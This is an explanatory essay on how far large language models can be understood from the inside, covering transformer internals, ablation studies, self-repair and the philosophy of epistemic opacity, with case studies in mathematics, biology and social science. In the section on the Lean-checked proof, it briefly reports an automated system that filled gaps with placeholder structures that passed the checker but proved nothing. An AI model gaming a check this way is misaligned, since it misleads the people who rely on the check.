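# How far large language models can be understood from the inside, and what that means for their use in science

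## Parameters, activations and layers: what a language model consists of

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and calculates, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write an answer, the program picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. Nearly all such programs are neural networks of one design, the transformer, which dates from 2017. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and its output depends on the billions of numbers used in them. Programmers write the operations, and an automatic procedure called training finds the numbers.

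As a result, the people who build a model mostly cannot explain how it works. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and that almost none of them understand the mechanisms it produces. Scientists have little basis for judging a model's prediction if nobody knows what it rests on, and they also miss a chance to learn from the model. Sharkey and colleagues argue that where a model outperforms every tool people have designed, as in protein folding, it probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know.

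A running model contains parameters and activations, both of which are numbers. Parameters, also called weights, are set during training and stay the same whatever the user types. Each one determines how strongly one unit of the network acts on another. Activations are the values the units take as the network processes a particular text, so they change with the text. Researchers who have the model on their own machines can print out all of these numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, and points out that the numbers are still not an explanation.

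### One sentence through a transformer

A good model continues the text "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses this example in its study of how models retrieve facts, and the text is short enough to follow from input to output.

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed list of words and word fragments. It splits rare names into several tokens. For example, the models in that study split the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For simplicity, we will treat each of the five words here as one token. The network then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. "Music" gets the same embedding whether the word before it is "Beats" or "Chamber", so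 at this stage nothing at that position indicates a company.

From here on each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the running vectors and adds the result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through it. If $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

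$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m$ from its feed-forward part, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron).

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At "by", a head computes a score for each position up to and including "by", turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds to the stream at "by" a weighted mix of what the streams at those positions contain. Positions further on in the text are out of its reach. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head as

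$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad A_{i} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $X_{\le i}$ stacks the vectors up to position $i$, $d_h$ is the size of the head, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The two $W$ matrices consist of parameters. $W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head reads from, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it carries over from them. The weights $A$ are activations, which the head computes anew for each text. If $A$ is 0.8 for "Music", most of what this head adds at "by" comes from the stream at "Music".

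The MLP comes next, and it treats every position separately. It consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the vector at its position, entry by entry, with its own list of input weights, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a non-linear function $g$. The result is the neuron's activation. In the simplest version $g$ leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero, so a sum of 2 gives an activation of 2 and a sum of −3 gives 0. Each neuron also has a list of output weights, and it adds that list to the stream, scaled by its activation:

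$$m_i = \sum_u n_u\, w_u^{\mathrm{out}}, \qquad n_u = g(x_i \cdot w_u^{\mathrm{in}})$$

In one common interpretation, reported by Ferrando and colleagues, the input weights act as a pattern detector and the output weights are what the network adds when the pattern is present. Without the function $g$, the input and output weights would multiply out into a single matrix, and a stack of MLPs could do no more than one matrix multiplication.

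After the last layer, the network takes the vector at the final position, "by", and multiplies it by one more table of parameters, the unembedding matrix. This gives a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. (The formulas above leave out a rescaling of the vectors before each step.) Since each layer only adds to the stream, the score of "Apple" is a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. We can therefore calculate how much a given head contributed directly to that score. The head's indirect contribution, through its effect on later layers, is not in that term and is much harder to determine.

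### The size of a current model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers, running vectors of 7,168 numbers and 1.6 trillion parameters (DeepSeek, 2026). The MLP in each layer is divided into 385 blocks, or experts, of 3,072 neurons each. One expert always runs, and a small routing step picks six more for each token. The model therefore has about 72 million neurons, but for any one token it uses only about 1.3 million of them and 49 billion of its parameters. Each neuron has three lists of 7,168 weights, because the model uses a variant of $g$ that takes two input lists, and these lists account for nearly all of the 1.6 trillion parameters.

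Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of designs, lists models with 2.8 trillion parameters. It also shows how much current models differ from the plain transformer. GLM-5.4, from November 2026, sends each token through its 28 middle layers twice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps four residual streams side by side and feeds each layer a mixture of them. Much of what researchers know about the insides of language models comes from older, plainer networks and may not hold for newer ones.

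### How the parameters get their values

Training starts from random parameters. The network receives a passage of text and predicts each next token, and a number called the loss records how badly it did: minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that really came next. If the next token was "Apple" and the network had given it a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. At a probability of 0.9 it is 0.1. Calculus then supplies a slope for every parameter, meaning how fast the loss would change if that one parameter went up slightly while all the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves each parameter $w$ a small step against its slope,

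$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step, and then repeats with fresh text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went through 33 trillion tokens, at most 94.4 million at a time, which means at least 350,000 rounds. (DeepSeek used refined versions of the rule.) Further training on chosen tasks then adjusted the parameters again.

Training adjusts each parameter in steps that lower the loss, given the current values of all the others. No one assigns a neuron its function, and what it responds to can change during training. In Quanta Magazine, Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the process to growing tomatoes, where you water and weed but still have no idea how the plant works.

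### Representation and ablation

To find out what the parts do, researchers read activations and change them. A pattern of activations that carries information about something is called a representation of it. For example, Geva and colleagues gave the name "Iron Man" to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and took the vector at the last token after 40 of the model's 48 layers. They multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the output of the last layer. The highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark". None of these words was in the input, so the vector represents a good deal about the character.

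That the information is there does not prove that the network uses it. For this one needs ablation: remove a part by setting its activation to zero, to an average or to its value on another input, and see what changes. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this to six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, with 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They wrote pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "the key" and "the keys", where the right continuation flips from "is" to "are". For each task they estimated how much every neuron contributed, took the top 0.1%, and gave those neurons the activations that belonged to the other input of the pair. (In a model like OLMo-2-32B, with about 1.8 million neurons, 0.1% is some 1,800.)

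Ablating neurons identified from one language task reduced accuracy by 20.4% on the other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on everything else. The separation was less clean for physical reasoning, where the drops were 16.0% and 4.1%. Setting the neurons to zero or to an average gave similar results, so the drops do not seem to be an artifact of the replacement value. This kind of ablation shows that certain neurons matter for a task, but not what they compute.

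Geva and colleagues got closer to the computation by combining both tools. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, each on about 1,200 questions that it answered correctly. Their account of how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" has three steps.

The early layers add information about the company to the vector at the subject's last token, here "Music". To measure this across many subjects, the team calculated what share of the vector's 50 top-scoring tokens also appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rises through the layers to nearly 50%, whereas the average of the subject's embeddings gives only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. The team zeroed what different components add at that position, ten layers at a time, and traced most of the information to the early MLPs.

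Next, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the final position, and then attention heads in the upper layers retrieve the answer from the subject tokens. The evidence for this order comes from ablating attention weights. When the team blocked attention from the final position to the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer dropped by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

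The account is good but incomplete. The last step, in which heads extract the answer, appeared in about 70% of the predictions, so something else happens in the rest. Later work has mostly kept the outline but added complications. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the canonical picture and adds that several mechanisms contribute to the same answer, with their effects adding together. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds the same two sites in newer models, early layers at the subject and middle-to-late layers at the final position. But the wording of the question matters. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), when the subject is a single token, recall concentrates on the token after it.

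### The aim of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the steps by which a network gets from input to output. Elhage and colleagues compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In Sharkey and colleagues' account, researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Even the splitting is difficult, because many neurons and attention heads, the obvious parts to choose, respond to several unrelated things. This may be because the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, a hypothesis known as superposition. Researchers therefore also look for circuits, small portions of the computation that together produce one behaviour.

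According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the name "mechanistic interpretability" arose to set the field apart from methods that explained a model only by analysing its inputs and outputs. Testing a model by its outputs is simpler and often enough. If you ask a model a thousand questions about company ownership and count the right answers, you learn how often it is right on questions like those, but not what it bases its answers on. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a classifier will do well on test photographs of anglers holding their catch, but may fail on a photograph of a fish in the sea.

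Sharkey and colleagues say that understanding a network requires knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. The account of "Beats Music" partly meets this demanding standard. It predicts which connections must be cut, and in which layers, to make the model lose the answer. It does not predict which facts a model will get wrong, because Geva and colleagues looked only at questions that the models answered correctly.

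## What opacity means in science, and when it matters

Most scientists who use a language model have no account of it as detailed as Geva and colleagues' account of how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by". Whether they need one depends on what they want to claim. Philosophers of science call this lack of knowledge epistemic opacity ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). They were already debating it in relation to computer simulations before large language models existed.

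### Epistemic opacity and three kinds of transparency

The term comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who in 2004 was thinking of computations that run too fast for people to follow in detail. Under his more exact definition from 2009, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether the person may rely on the result. So a network can be opaque to its users and a little less so to the researchers who study it, and it can become less opaque over time. Opacity also depends on the claim, because an element that matters for one claim can be irrelevant to another.

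Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, takes over the idea but drops the emphasis on speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, she points out, and anyone can go through it afterwards. She divides transparency into three kinds:

- Transparency of the algorithm, which she also calls functional transparency, means knowing the high-level rules that turn the input into the output.
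- Transparency of structure means understanding how the code carries out those rules. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways, so you can know which algorithm a program uses and still not see how these particular lines do it.
- Transparency of the run means knowing what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

A system can have one of these without the others. Creel's example is climate models, which people wrote but still cannot fully describe. Over the years, scientists add sub-models for clouds, ice and vegetation, and programmers make them work together with fixes that have no basis in theory. The fixes work, but they change what the whole program does, so the simple description of its algorithm is no longer quite true.

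The gap is wider in a trained neural network. Creel notes that machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that the learning produces. People write only the first. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) grants that a network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since every weight is open to inspection, but argues that nobody can translate the resulting formula into statements about what the network models. A full printout of the activations therefore gives transparency of the run without the other two kinds.

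### Unreliable, secret and complicated models

Opacity is a separate problem from a model making mistakes, being kept secret by its owner, or being very big, though people often mean one of these when they call a model a black box.

Take reliability first. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. It uses a score in which each term is 0 or 1:

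$$s = 1.0\,(\text{abnormal ECG}) + 1.0\,(\text{raised troponin}) + 0.5\,(\text{age over 65}) - 1.0\,(\text{clear non-cardiac cause})$$

A clinic uses a score to decide which patients see a cardiologist first. Patients with a score of 2 or more go to the front of the queue. A 70-year-old with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5 and waits. If a blood test then shows raised troponin, a sign of damage to the heart muscle, the score rises to 2.5, and every nurse can see why. The clinic later adds a chatbot. When a physician asks it what exactly would change its recommendation, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. The score is transparent and the chatbot is opaque, but the clinic would have to follow the patients to find out which one sends the right people to the cardiologist.

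Creel analyzes the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access to a system. She leaves out secrecy and users' lack of training. DeepSeek published V4-Pro's parameters, for example, but that did not make the model's algorithm known. Distinguishing these kinds of opacity is useful because, as *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) suggests, the best way to make a system transparent depends on where its opacity comes from. Disclosure rules help against secrecy, and teaching users helps when they lack expertise, but neither helps much in understanding 1.6 trillion learned parameters.

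Size makes a model harder to understand, but a large model need not be opaque in every part. Although nobody can hold a linear regression with ten thousand variables in their head, each coefficient belongs to a named variable, and you can look up what the model does with any one of them. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, mention an example from physics, lattice gauge theory, which computes the behaviour of quarks numerically on a grid. The calculations are huge, but every one of them implements a known theory.

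They therefore distinguish two terms that physicists often use interchangeably. They define interpretability as being able to work out, at least roughly, what goes on inside a model and how its output comes about, and explainability as being able to map that interpretation onto existing knowledge of the field. Newton's law of gravity is just as interpretable with the wrong value for the gravitational constant, because its form is equally simple. A researcher may also find out what a layer of an image network responds to without being able to connect it to anything physical. The model is then interpretable to some degree but not explainable.

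### The argument that opaque models cannot give understanding

The case against opaque models in science has four premises.

1. Scientific understanding of a phenomenon requires an explanation of why it occurs.
2. Scientists can get such an explanation from a model only if they know how the model gets from input to output.
3. They are entitled to accept what comes out of the model only if they can examine the reasons inside it.
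4. Nobody can do this with a trained neural network.

If all four are true, a neural network may predict a phenomenon perfectly without helping scientists understand it or even entitling them to assert the prediction.

Few people reject the first premise outright, but some doubt that science should always hold out for understanding. Humphreys wrote that where people cannot remove opacity, they must stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel replies that this leaves errors in place. Often scientists cannot compute the result another way, so they can only notice that a program has produced an artifact by looking at how it got there. She cites the Large Hadron Collider, where software keeps about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Physicists there considered using neural networks to choose which collisions to keep. If a network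 discarded something interesting, they could not detect the loss from its record on the collisions it kept.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan rejects the second premise. She argues that understanding is limited by weak evidence that the model is connected to its target in the way scientists suppose, which she calls link uncertainty. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can add to a doctor's understanding, because there is independent evidence that the look of a lesion is related to the disease. An equally opaque network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces may do better than chance yet explain nothing, since nobody has established what in the photographs it depends on or how that relates to orientation.

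This seems right, but scientists sometimes have to look inside the model to establish the link. The classifier that identified fish by the anglers' fingers was poorly linked to its target. Someone could discover this from the outside by testing it on photographs of fish in the sea, but only if they thought to do so. Scientists know what to test when they know a lot about the target, so Sullivan's condition becomes hard to meet from the outside where they know little, which is where they would most like to learn from a model.

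Duede argues against the third premise using an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery and the context of justification. How a scientist came up with a hypothesis, even if it was in a dream, has no bearing on whether it is true, and the hypothesis is judged by the evidence. If scientists use a network's output only to decide where to look, the network's opacity is harmless, because the final claim doesn't rest on that output.

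His example comes from knot theory. Mathematicians describe knots with both geometric and algebraic quantities, and suspected that the two were related but did not know how. A team trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from the geometric ones. The network was right 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so some relation had to exist. The team then measured how strongly the loss responded to each input and found that three inputs mattered most. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope of a knot, and conjectured that it is roughly twice the signature. Their first precise version of the conjecture was false, but they proved a corrected one, and the proof does not use the network.

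Duede presents this as discovery with a fully opaque model. That is slightly too strong, because the team used the network's gradients, which required access to its weights. But they learned from the gradients only which inputs to look at, and nothing about the procedure, so his main point stands. Gambhir and colleagues appear to contradict him when they write that a genuine scientific discovery must be both highly interpretable and explainable. I think the conflict is mostly verbal, because the theorem about knots meets both requirements even though the network that led to it meets neither.

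Another way around the third premise is to hold that a method's reliability can justify trust in its results. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defends computational reliabilism, an externalist theory on which people can be justified in trusting a result without having access to what justifies it. Duede requires more. He says a good score on test data is evidence but typically falls short of the standards of most disciplines. In protein structure prediction, he says, scientists treat the network's output as a finding, so the network's opacity prevents part of the evaluation.

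The fourth premise is the one that interpretability research could overturn. It is too absolute as stated, because a model can be transparent in some respects and not others, and what is opaque at one time may not be at another. Geva and colleagues, for example, found out something about how two language models retrieve facts. How far such work can go with a large model is an empirical question, and how far it needs to go depends on what the model is used for.

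### A computer-checked proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks the argument and rejects any step that does not follow. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, stated that they had full confidence in the proof.

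Nobody needs to trace what happened inside Claude to accept the proof, because every step of the argument is in the file. The argument would be just as valid if Claude had written it at random. One program can check another without circularity because, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written the kernel several times in different languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. People still have to confirm that the theorem at the end of the file is the one they care about. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, the checkers did this first, using a definition in Mathlib that experts had reviewed. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) shows why this step matters. It describes an automated attempt to put another AI result into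 Lean, in which the system filled gaps with placeholder structures that passed the check but proved nothing.

The mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true, but not why. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Alpöge admitted that he did not yet fully understand the proof himself. Anyone could read any line of the proof, but nobody could state the overall argument, a kind of opacity that Creel's scheme describes well.

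To fix this, people worked on the proof and left the model alone. IThome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports some of the details. Only one of the roughly 175,000 files had comments. The final argument used 6.6% of the code and the rest built the tools for it, so deleting unused parts saved at most about 8%. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines. They had expanded all the definitions into one long proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and folded it up again. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the new code, and no mathematician had read it through when it came out. That was safe because the independent checkers could verify it like the old one.

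The explanation followed quickly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be divisible by high powers but stay limited in size, and to get the required estimates from the tension between the two. On December 2, twelve days after the announcement, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note on the core of the argument. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes the note as building on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein.

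Several essays from 2026 warn against the state mathematics was in during those twelve days. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares it to chess, where grandmasters trust an engine's move because the engine wins, even when they cannot explain why the move is good. He fears that science will end up with theories that predict accurately but that no human can understand. Scientists could then no longer argue about them, extend them or know where they fail. Park argues that a proof is a product, while understanding is a capacity that a country loses if it stops training mathematicians.

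The Riemann proof somewhat eases the first worry, since the incomprehensible version did not stay that way for long. It is less reassuring about another of Jeannot's points, that people might come to need AI to explain theories as well as to produce them. Sernau's team used Claude, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that Rubinstein had help from three AI systems. The Riemann hypothesis was also the most famous problem in mathematics, and hundreds of experts were eager to read the answer, attention that a correct but dull theorem about materials will not get.

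A record of what Claude tried and abandoned would be worth having. Human mathematicians spend months on approaches that fail, and learn from this which steps of the final proof matter. Terence Tao calls this knowledge around a proof its penumbra. Such a record might supply some of it, and keeping Claude's written work is much easier than interpreting its activations.

### A protein design tested in the laboratory

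Laboratory experiments can check some claims in biology, much as Lean checks proofs. Suppose a model proposes a sequence of amino acids for a protein that should bind to a certain virus. Chemists make the protein and measure whether it binds. If it does, the claim "this protein binds to this virus" rests on the measurement, and how the model came up with the sequence is irrelevant, as it was for the knots. If only ten designs in a hundred work, the other ninety cost money but don't mislead anyone, because they fail the test.

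However, the measurement does not show why the protein binds, whether a slightly changed version would also bind, or what the protein would do in a patient. More experiments can answer these questions. Looking inside the model might suggest which experiments to do first, and some researchers look there for biological knowledge that people do not yet have, but the evidence would still come from experiments.

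When scientists use a prediction without testing it in the laboratory, it matters what the prediction rests on. A biologist who builds an argument on a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction system, is using the output as a finding. Gambhir and colleagues call AlphaFold extremely difficult to interpret, but add that its design uses the known biological fact that parts of a protein close together in space tend to have correlated mutation histories. That is the kind of link Sullivan asks for. It gives biologists a reason to trust AlphaFold on proteins with many known relatives and to be more careful with those that have hardly any, without having to trace how it reached any particular prediction.

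### Labels for a social-science study

A political scientist wants to know whether tabloids are more hostile to immigrants than broadsheets. She has 200,000 articles, too many to read, so a language model labels each one as hostile or not. Gambhir and colleagues would call the model a surrogate, a fast substitute for a slower procedure, in this case careful reading by a person. They accept a black box as a surrogate if it accurately reproduces the slower procedure's results and its users have worked out where it stops doing so.

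The second condition is easy to neglect. Suppose that 20% of the articles are hostile in both kinds of newspaper, and that the model misses 10% of the hostile ones in both. It also flags some harmless articles as hostile: 5% of them in broadsheets, and 15% in tabloids, perhaps because it mistakes a blunt style for hostility. If $p$ is the true share of hostile articles, $m$ the rate of misses and $f$ the rate of false alarms, the share that the model reports is

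$$q = p\,(1-m) + (1-p)\,f$$

This comes to 22% for the broadsheets and 30% for the tabloids. With equal numbers of each, the model labels 90% of the articles correctly, but the study still reports a false difference of eight percentage points.

The remedy does not require any knowledge of the model's interior. The researcher draws a random sample from each kind of newspaper, has people label it, estimates $m$ and $f$ separately for each, and solves for $p$:

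$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - m - f}$$

Both shares come out at 20%. But she has to think of comparing tabloids with broadsheets. If the model's errors depend on something she hasn't thought to check, such as an article's length or the region it comes from, the samples will not reveal it. Tracing what the model responds to could suggest such factors for her to check.

She does need the run to be transparent, meaning that other researchers know the exact model, the instructions it received and the settings. If she used a commercial service and the company has since replaced the model, nobody can produce the labels again, and interpretability would not help.

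### A model offered as a theory of the mind

In the last case, the scientist claims that a language model is itself a theory of how people understand language or reason about one another. Here the claim is about the model's procedure, and a good score is weak evidence for that claim.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, apply a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr to language models. Marr wrote that to understand an information-processing system, we need to know what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical material the procedure runs in. Cognitive scientists hoped to find the brain's procedure without waiting for a full account of its neurons. With a language model, we know the hardware and the matrix multiplications exactly, and we know the training objective, but we don't know the procedure by which the model decides. Someone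 who offers an unexplained model as a theory of the mind therefore replaces one unknown procedure with another.

Research on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others know and believe, shows how little can be concluded from a model's test scores. In the classic test, a child sees someone put an object in one place and leave, then sees the object moved, and has to say where the person will look for it. In one study that Keller and Eisenmann review, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved about as many such tasks as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman changed the tasks slightly. In one of them, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the older GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person were fooled. A third group then found that many such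 errors disappeared once the text spelled out what a transparent bag implies, which suggests that the model had misunderstood the bag and was not failing to reason about beliefs.

These models are several generations old, and a newer one might answer every version correctly. The question would remain, because a person and a model can give the same answers by different procedures. To support the claim, a researcher would have to use mechanistic interpretability to trace how the model represents another person's belief and uses that representation to reach an answer. The researcher would then need evidence about human behaviour and brains to show that people do something similar.

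Researchers can make a weaker claim without tracing what happens inside a network. If a network trained only on text learns a certain rule of grammar, then text contains enough information for some learner to acquire that rule. This matters to linguists who had thought the rule must be innate, but they need to know what the network was trained on. Critics of one early study of GPT-4 objected that the test questions had probably been in its training data, so the model could have remembered the answers. Publishing a model's weights without its training data therefore doesn't give linguists what they need for this purpose.

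## Why the effect of one parameter depends on the others

In a linear regression, you can find out what one parameter does by changing it and seeing how the output changes. If the predicted price of a house rises by 2,000 euros per square metre, it does so whatever the other coefficients are, and the effects of several changes add up. In a neural network, the effects usually don't add up, because the network multiplies parameters by one another and applies non-linear functions to the results. This happens even in networks small enough to calculate by hand.

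### Weights that multiply each other

Take one input $x$ that passes through two weights in a row:

$$y = v\,w\,x$$

When all three are 1, $y$ is 1. Doubling $w$ alone adds 1 to the output, and so does doubling $v$ alone. Doubling both raises the output to 4, an increase of 3. The separate effects account for 2 of this increase, and the remaining 1 appears only when both weights change. Statisticians call this remainder an interaction, and any way of dividing it between $w$ and $v$ is arbitrary.

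The slope of $y$ with respect to $w$ is $v x$, so the effect of changing $w$ depends on $v$ and $x$. If $v$ were 0, changing $w$ would have no effect. Training still works because its steps are tiny. If $w$, $v$ and $x$ all start at 1, raising both weights by 0.01 gives $y = 1.0201$, and the interaction accounts for only 0.0001 of that. Removing a whole attention head is a large change, so the interactions can be as large as the individual effects.

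Doubling $w$ and halving $v$ leaves the output the same for every $x$. This also works for a neuron with the simplest $g$, which only turns negative sums into zero, because doubling its input weights doubles its activation and halving its output weights cancels this. Reordering an MLP's neurons also leaves its output unchanged, because the MLP adds up their outputs. The 3,072 neurons in one expert of DeepSeek-V4-Pro can be arranged in $3072!$ orders, a number with more than 9,000 digits, and the model has over 23,000 experts.

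An enormous number of parameter settings therefore compute the same function, so you can learn almost nothing about whether two models compute the same thing by comparing their weights one by one. The slopes also differ between these settings. With $w = 2$ and $v = \tfrac12$, the slope for $w$ is a half and the slope for $v$ is 2, whereas both were 1 before. A neuron's contribution to the residual stream stays the same, which is one reason to study that contribution instead of single weights.

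### Inputs with no effect of their own

The next network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

ReLU is the function $g$ just described. The last column of the table shows what happens if the output weight of $h_2$ is −1 instead of −2.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | $h_1 - h_2$ |
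|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the weight at −2, the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, a function known as exclusive or. Switching on $x_1$ raises the output by 1 if $x_2$ is off and lowers it by 1 if $x_2$ is on, so its average effect is zero. A linear regression on the four cases would give both inputs a coefficient of zero, although together they determine the output completely. Similarly, adding "not" to "the film was good" makes a review worse, while adding it to "the film was bad" makes it better.

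With the weight at −1, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1. The network now computes a different function, although both hidden neurons have the same activations as before. So even a complete record of when $h_2$ is active would not be enough to determine what it is for.

Parts that cancel each other can also look necessary when they aren't. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with three parts, one that passes on $x_2$ and two that pass on $x_1$. The network combines their outputs by exclusive or, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel and the result is $x_2$. Removing one copy of $x_1$ makes the result wrong, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Someone who removes one part at a time will therefore conclude that all three are needed, although the part that passes on $x_2$ is enough.

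### Redundant parts and self-repair

Redundancy leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose two units $a$ and $b$ both have the value 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1:

$$y = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

This is the last row of the table with the weight at −1. Removing either $a$ or $b$ alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both takes it to 0. Someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

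Something similar happens in trained models. GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, continues "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads are largely responsible for writing that name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that "Mary" normally scores 2.57 higher than "John", which makes it about 13 times as likely. Ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating those as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

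Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found it when they ablated whole attention layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They were surprised to see it even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would have given the network a reason to learn backups.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is the term it adds to the score of the correct next token. If that term is 0.5 and ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda ablated every head of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens of ordinary text, and did the same with other models on smaller samples. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair,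 but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes ablating a head improved the prediction.

Part of this self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from backups. Before computing the scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by roughly its own length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the scores grow. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the self-repair of direct effects to this rescaling.

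Researchers disagree about what the rest consists of. Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that become active when the main ones fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They gave true and false statements to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the difference between the answers. They reduced the signal in these neurons in steps and measured what 81 units elsewhere in the network contributed at each step. If a backup switched on once the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. For 68 of the 81 units, the contribution changed linearly with the signal, and for 52 of those it moved in the opposite direction. These 52 units counteract the main neurons all the time, and ablation only removes what they were counteracting.

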